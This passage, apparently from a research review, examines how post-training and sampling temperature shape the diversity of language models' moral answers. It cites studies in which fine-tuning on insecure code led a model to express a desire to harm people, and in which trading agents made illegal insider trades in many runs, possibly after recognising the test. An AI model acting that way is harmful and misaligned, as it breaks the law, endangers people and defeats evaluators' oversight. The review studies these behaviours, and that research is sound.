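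If two answers earn the same reward, the formula keeps their ratio the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case by training a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the reference model already preferred. The optimum keeps both numbers if the reference model produces both, so chance during training probably contributed. A view can likewise disappear during training even when it earns as much reward as a conflicting view.

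Their remedy adds a bonus to the reward for every answer above a quality threshold. The bonus depends on how improbable the answer is under the reference model, and it makes all answers above the threshold equally probable at the optimum. In the Qwen experiment, many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. In the meat example, if all three answers were above the threshold, the remedy would turn 60/30/10 into equal thirds. Slocum and colleagues instead aim to match the raters' proportions. Neither method is designed to restore the proportions in the pretraining text.

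Both papers agree that the usual objective, solved perfectly at a typical $\beta$, puts nearly all of the probability on one answer when rewards differ, so better optimisation can't fix the problem. Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty because it makes variety depend on staying close to the reference model, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues blame the combination of reward differences, reference probabilities and a low $\beta$. The second description is more accurate, since without any penalty the optimum would contain only the highest-reward answers. The penalty preserves whatever spread is left, but developers give it very little weight. Slocum and colleagues do have a practical point, because raising $\beta$ would also hold back the improvements developers wanted.

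Neither account explains most of the loss in Olmo 3. Its reinforcement-learning stage had no KL penalty, yet during that stage diversity rose slightly in Think and fell by only 5 points in Instruct. The KL argument could apply to the 23 points that Instruct lost in DPO, but Think lost 62 points in supervised fine-tuning, which involves neither a reward nor a KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues also studied versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and these kept 93% of their diversity on average. Several of those versions were rewarded for mathematics or code, so the result is weak evidence of what a reward that favors one moral view would do.

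### One interpretation: choosing a persona

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues is one way to understand all of these stages. In this model, post-training favors and refines the Assistant, one of the characters learned in pretraining. The Assistant's answers agree with one another for much the same reason that one author's answers do. If the Assistant hedges about eating meat, the hedge is that character's own response rather than a blend of the vegan's and the farmer's views.

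A strong form of the idea treats fine-tuning as conditioning. Each training example counts as evidence about who is speaking and raises the weight of the characters who would have written that answer. The result is again a posterior over authors, now conditioned on the fine-tuning data instead of the opening sentences. The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{R(y)/\beta}$ in place of the likelihood.

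The idea helps explain why narrow training can change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also led it to express a desire to harm people. A person who secretly plants security holes is more likely to be malicious in general, so training on such code makes the model give more weight to malicious characters. By the same logic, training an assistant on answers about a few moral issues could shift its views on many others.

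Other evidence counts against the strong form of the conditioning view, which holds that post-training only teaches a model which character the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin and ask for help with a harmless probability problem if it lands heads, or with poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, whereas the pretrained model gave each side about 50% over many versions of the test. Because the coin flip is in the user's message, a model that had learned only which character the Assistant is should have no reason to favor heads. The researchers suggest that the Assistant's traits may also affect other text, and they consider the conditioning view somewhat too strong.

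Marks and colleagues are confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave. They don't know whether post-training also gives a model goals that belong to none of its characters, or whether their account will stay accurate as developers spend more on post-training, which already grew substantially during 2025.

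## Tests: moral answers at different temperatures

Post-training usually narrows the spread of a model's answers, and temperature can only rescale the remaining spread. Researchers who varied the temperature on moral questions found effects from about zero to 48 percentage points. The effects differed mostly because some models were more evenly split between answers than others and because the researchers counted different things.

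### Do sampled answers follow the probabilities?

Answers sampled at $T = 1$ should appear as often as the model's probabilities imply. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) checked this on moral dilemmas with two open models, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3.6, because the check required access to the models' internal probabilities. The paper's main study put 20 dilemmas, on subjects such as sacrificial harm and assisted dying, to ten commercial models in 1.35 million trials, all at $T = 1$.

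Huang computed the log-odds of each answer twice, once from the model's probabilities and once from how often the model gave that answer when sampled. If sampling follows the probabilities, a line fitted to these pairs has a slope of 1. The model's effective temperature is 1 divided by the slope. It was 1.00 for Nemotron, with a 95% interval of 0.98 to 1.02, and 0.90 for Qwen. Qwen's answers were therefore slightly more lopsided than its probabilities, so an 80/20 split would come out as about 82/18.

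Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) made a similar check at several temperatures in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. They used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a psychological test whose 30 questions cover harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The models answered as 100 personas and had to begin each reply with a rating from 0 to 5. For five OpenAI models, the researchers used the probabilities of the six digits to calculate results for a range of temperatures. They then sampled 50 answers per persona and question from the smallest models at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. The sampled results agreed well with the calculated ones.

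### Everyday dilemmas at two temperatures

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* uses 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. People gave 51,776 verdicts on them, an average of 32 per dilemma. GPT-4o mini first rewrote the posts to make them harder for a model to recognise. Each model then judged every dilemma as many times as people had, calling the behaviour either acceptable or unacceptable.

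The score is the gap between the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable and the share of answers in which the model called it acceptable, averaged over all dilemmas. Lower is better. If 60% of people find a behaviour acceptable and the model always calls it acceptable, the gap for that dilemma is 0.40.

| Model | $T = 0$ | $T = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
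| Claude 3 Opus | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 1.5, 72 billion | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Panel of several models | 0.29 | 0.22 |

All ten models in the study came closer to people at $T = 1$ than under greedy decoding, by between 0.03 and 0.12. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved the most, by 0.12. The gap can't change by more than the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts does, so that share must have moved by at least 12 points on average. The model therefore had minority verdicts that greedy decoding had hidden.

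The improvement doesn't show that the proportions were right. The researchers sorted the dilemmas into five nearly equal groups, from those where 50–60% of people agreed to those where 90–100% did, so the average majority was about 75%. A program that tossed a coin for every verdict would therefore have an average gap of about 0.25, and so would one that always gave the majority's verdict. GPT-4o mini's average gap at $T = 1$ was also about 0.25.

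The models did worst on the dilemmas that divided people most. On those, the GPT models often gave the same verdict every time, usually "acceptable", so their gap was about 0.34 even at $T = 1$, far larger than coin tosses would have produced.

Changing the prompt reduced the gap more than raising the temperature did. The researchers added a few moral values to each query, such as honesty or autonomy, drawn at random according to how often people had appealed to them on that topic. The gap fell to 0.08, compared with 0.22 for the panel of models. The method resembles sampling from a mixture of authors. It might work less well for other people, because the value frequencies came from the same commenters whose verdicts the models were meant to match.

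### An illegal trade

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) report the largest effect of temperature, in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They used a published scenario in which an AI agent that trades stocks can profit illegally from inside information. They ran seven models at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with 300 runs at each, and counted how often the agent made the illegal trade.

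DeepSeek V3.1 made the trade in 5.3% of runs at $T = 0$ and 53.3% at $T = 0.6$, so testing it only at $T = 0$ would underestimate its rate at $T = 0.6$ by a factor of ten. Its rate fell somewhat at higher temperatures. The rate for Qwen3, with 235 billion parameters, rose from 1.7% at $T = 0$ to about 30% at $T = 0.7$ and above. Mistral Small 3.2 made the trade in 59% to 76% of runs at every temperature, while Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS almost never did.

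Qwen's results roughly fit the temperature formula. If the decision were a single choice between two tokens, a 30% share at $T = 0.7$ would imply 12% at $T = 0.3$ and 36% at $T = 1$. The measured shares were at least 16% at $T = 0.3$ and about 30% at $T = 1$.

DeepSeek's results fit less well because they decline after a peak, whereas in a single choice between two tokens, the less probable one never becomes less likely as the temperature rises. Chance could explain some of the decline. An agent can also write text before it trades, and low temperatures make the trade rarer if more openings lead to it than to a refusal.

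The rates at $T = 0$ are also odd. Exact greedy decoding should give the same decision in all 300 runs, yet Mistral made the trade in no more than 76% of them. Libert and colleagues found that rates differed by 3 to 10 percentage points between repeated batches of 300 runs, and that lowering the temperature didn't reduce this variation. If a model were evenly split at $T = 1$, the rates from six batches would typically span about 7 points by chance. At $T = 0$, rounding errors on the servers are a more likely cause of the variation.

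### How the split limits the effect

When there are two possible tokens, greedy decoding always produces the more probable one, while sampling at $T = 1$ produces the other at a rate equal to its probability. Switching from greedy decoding to $T = 1$ therefore changes at most 50% of the answers, and almost none when one token has nearly all the probability. The table shows how often the less probable answer appears at other temperatures, given its probability at $T = 1$.

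| Share at $T = 1$ | $T = 0.3$ | $T = 0.6$ | $T = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 21% | 34% | 43% |
| 10% | 0.07% | 2.5% | 19% |
| 0.1% | practically never | 0.001% | 1% |

The models that never made the illegal trade probably belong in the bottom row. They also refused in all 27,000 runs of reworded versions of the scenario. Libert and colleagues say the models may have a firm disposition against insider trading, or may have learned to recognise a published test. In either case, changing the temperature between 0 and 1 would have no visible effect.

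In an example from outside ethics, *B-score* (2025) asked GPT-4o for a random digit 1,000 separate times. The model favoured 7 at every temperature from 0 to 1.5, although other digits became more common at 1.5. Letting the model see its earlier answers varied the digits more than raising the temperature did, because it could then avoid repeating itself.

In Huang's data, many moral answers appear nearly as fixed. When Huang gave Claude models the same prompts two to four weeks later, 97.5% to 98.8% of the answers matched, even at $T = 1$. A 99-to-1 split on each prompt would give roughly this rate. For a GPT model retested after a few days, 85.6% of the answers matched, which corresponds to a split of about 92 to 8. These are averages, so a few evenly divided prompts could account for much of the disagreement.

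Reasoning before answering can narrow the split further. Huang measured each model's stance on a dilemma from its ratings of both options, on a scale from −1 to +1, and then estimated how sharply its forced choices switched from one option to the other as the stance crossed zero. The width of this switch, $s$, sets how often a model with stance $\theta$ picks the option it favours:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta/s}}$$

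This leaves out the effects of wording and order. A model with a mild preference of 0.1 picks the favoured option 58% of the time when $s = 0.3$ and 97% of the time when $s = 0.03$. When Huang turned on reasoning in the two open models, $s$ fell from 0.27 to 0.15 in Qwen and from 0.30 to 0.13 in Nemotron. Halving $s$ doubles the log-odds, just as halving the temperature would. A reasoning model can therefore give the same verdict almost every time at $T = 1$, even on a question where it has only a slight preference.

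### What the researchers counted

Costa and colleagues calculated two measures from the same data. "Robustness" is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of a model's ratings when it answers the same question repeatedly as the same persona, and it fell quickly as the temperature rose. Temperature had a much smaller, moderate effect on "susceptibility", which is how much the average ratings differ between personas.

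Suppose at $T = 1$ one persona rates an item 4 in 60% of answers and 3 in the rest, while another rates it 1 in 60% and 2 in the rest. Each persona's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.49, and the averages are 3.6 and 1.4. At $T = 0$, the personas always answer 4 and 1, so the standard deviation is zero. Lowering the temperature therefore raises robustness from about 2 to infinity, but increases the distance between the personas only from 2.2 to 3. Whether a researcher would call this a huge effect depends on whether they care about disagreement within each persona or only compare personas.

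For their main comparison of 15 models, Costa and colleagues used $T = 0.1$, which turns a 60/40 split at $T = 1$ into about 98/2. The standard deviation of the ratings averaged 0.009 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.31 for DeepSeek V3. If DeepSeek V3 were choosing between two neighbouring ratings, it would need a split of about 55/45 on a typical question at $T = 1$ to vary that much at $T = 0.1$. That many near-ties seem unlikely, so something besides the sampling of the rating may have added variation.

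The effect of temperature is even harder to see in rankings. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 15 countries in pairs, choosing, for example, which has a more interesting culture or is more democratic. They asked each question on its own and as part of a writing task, such as a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. The writing task changed the results far more than temperature or paraphrasing did. The choices differed significantly in 37% of 300 comparisons between two tasks.

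The ranking is based on which countries win their comparisons. A country that wins each one 60% of the time at $T = 1$ and every time at $T = 0$ can keep the same rank, even though the minority answer has disappeared. A new writing task can reverse who wins, because it changes which authors would plausibly have written the text. Temperature could in principle have reversed some pairs too, because the models reasoned for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

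A second experiment by Trhlik and colleagues came closer to testing moral judgement than asking models to choose the country with "better vibes". It estimated how models trade off outcomes, such as how many lives in one region count as much as one life in another. The writing task changed these exchange rates by a median factor of 2.47.

### Rewording compared with temperature

*SaGE* (2024) reports that the consistency of moral answers doesn't depend on temperature. Models answered the same question five times, and also five paraphrases of it, at several temperatures. The paper bases its conclusion about real use on the paraphrases. If a model already answers the paraphrases differently, lowering the temperature can't make those answers agree, and can only make the model give the same answer to each paraphrase more reliably. The result is therefore compatible with Costa and colleagues' finding,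 which concerned repeated answers to identical prompts.

Libert and colleagues measured both effects in the insider-trading scenario. They changed details such as company names, tool names and sentence structure without changing the moral choice, and ran each version 300 times at $T = 0.7$.

| Model | Range across temperatures | Range across rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 48 points | 71 points |
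| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | about 28 | 49 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 17 | 71 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS | about 0 | 0 |

Rewording had a larger effect than temperature on every model whose answers changed with either. Llama 3.3 varied most across rewordings, from 0% to 88.7%. However, the researchers tried more rewordings than temperatures, so rewording had more chances to produce an extreme result.

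In their main study, Libert and colleagues tested nine models on three new scenarios at $T = 0.7$. In one, a financial company's assistant had to decide whether to explain a privacy policy or just link to it. Six of the models explained it in about half of their runs, and the researchers concluded that the same prompt gave opposite verdicts about half the time. But they had averaged the rates over five paraphrases. If two paraphrases always produced an explanation, two never did and one was evenly split, the average would be 50%, although four of the five prompts gave the same answer every time. Changing the temperature would then affect only the evenly split prompt.

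The word used to express a verdict can affect a model's answers more than temperature does. Huang asked models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it, so "yes" meant opposite verdicts in the two questions. With "yes" listed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning chose the option with the better overall consequences 91 percentage points less often when "yes" stood for it than when "no" did. This figure is uncertain because only 43% of the sets of prompts had complete, readable answers. A researcher who asked only one version could draw 1,000 answers at $T = 1$ and still mistake a bias against the word "yes" for a moral view.

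Huang also had models state their decisions in their own words, and a second model classified the replies. Two such classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies, and 97.5% of the replies were clearly on one side. These stances closely matched the models' ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87. Sampling free text like this at several temperatures would avoid the problem with "yes" and "no".

### Choosing a temperature

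Low temperature makes moral tests look more precise than they are. At $T = 0$, a thousand answers to one question may contain no more information than the first. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), which tests models on utilitarian dilemmas, used a temperature above zero because the second most probable token could lead to a completely different answer.

Sampling at $T = 1$ avoids this but requires many answers. To estimate an even split to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about 385 answers to each question. Temperatures well above 1 produce more invalid replies. Researchers who discard these should report how many they discarded at each temperature, because the discarded replies may not be a random sample.

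If a company reveals token probabilities, Costa and colleagues' method needs only one query per persona and question. That query gives the probabilities of all six ratings, from which the researcher can calculate the distribution at any temperature. Sampling took ten queries per persona and question, or 30,000 for each model at a single temperature. The method works only if the verdict is the first token of the reply, so it can't replace sampling for models that reason first or answer in free text.

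### Assistants and pretrained models

Almost all the models in these tests are assistants, so small effects of temperature are weak evidence about what pretraining preserved. Temperature should have a larger effect on a pretrained model with a wider spread of answers. For example, pretrained Gemma splits about 72 to 28 on ambiguous MoralChoice dilemmas, so the share of its preferred answer should fall by about 28 points between greedy decoding and $T = 1$. The post-trained version is nearly certain of its answers, so its share would barely change.

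That prediction comes from the temperature formula and an average over many dilemmas. Researchers could test it by giving the same dilemmas to a pretrained model and its post-trained version at several temperatures and classifying the stance of each reply. They would need to allow for more unusable replies from the pretrained model, especially at high temperatures.
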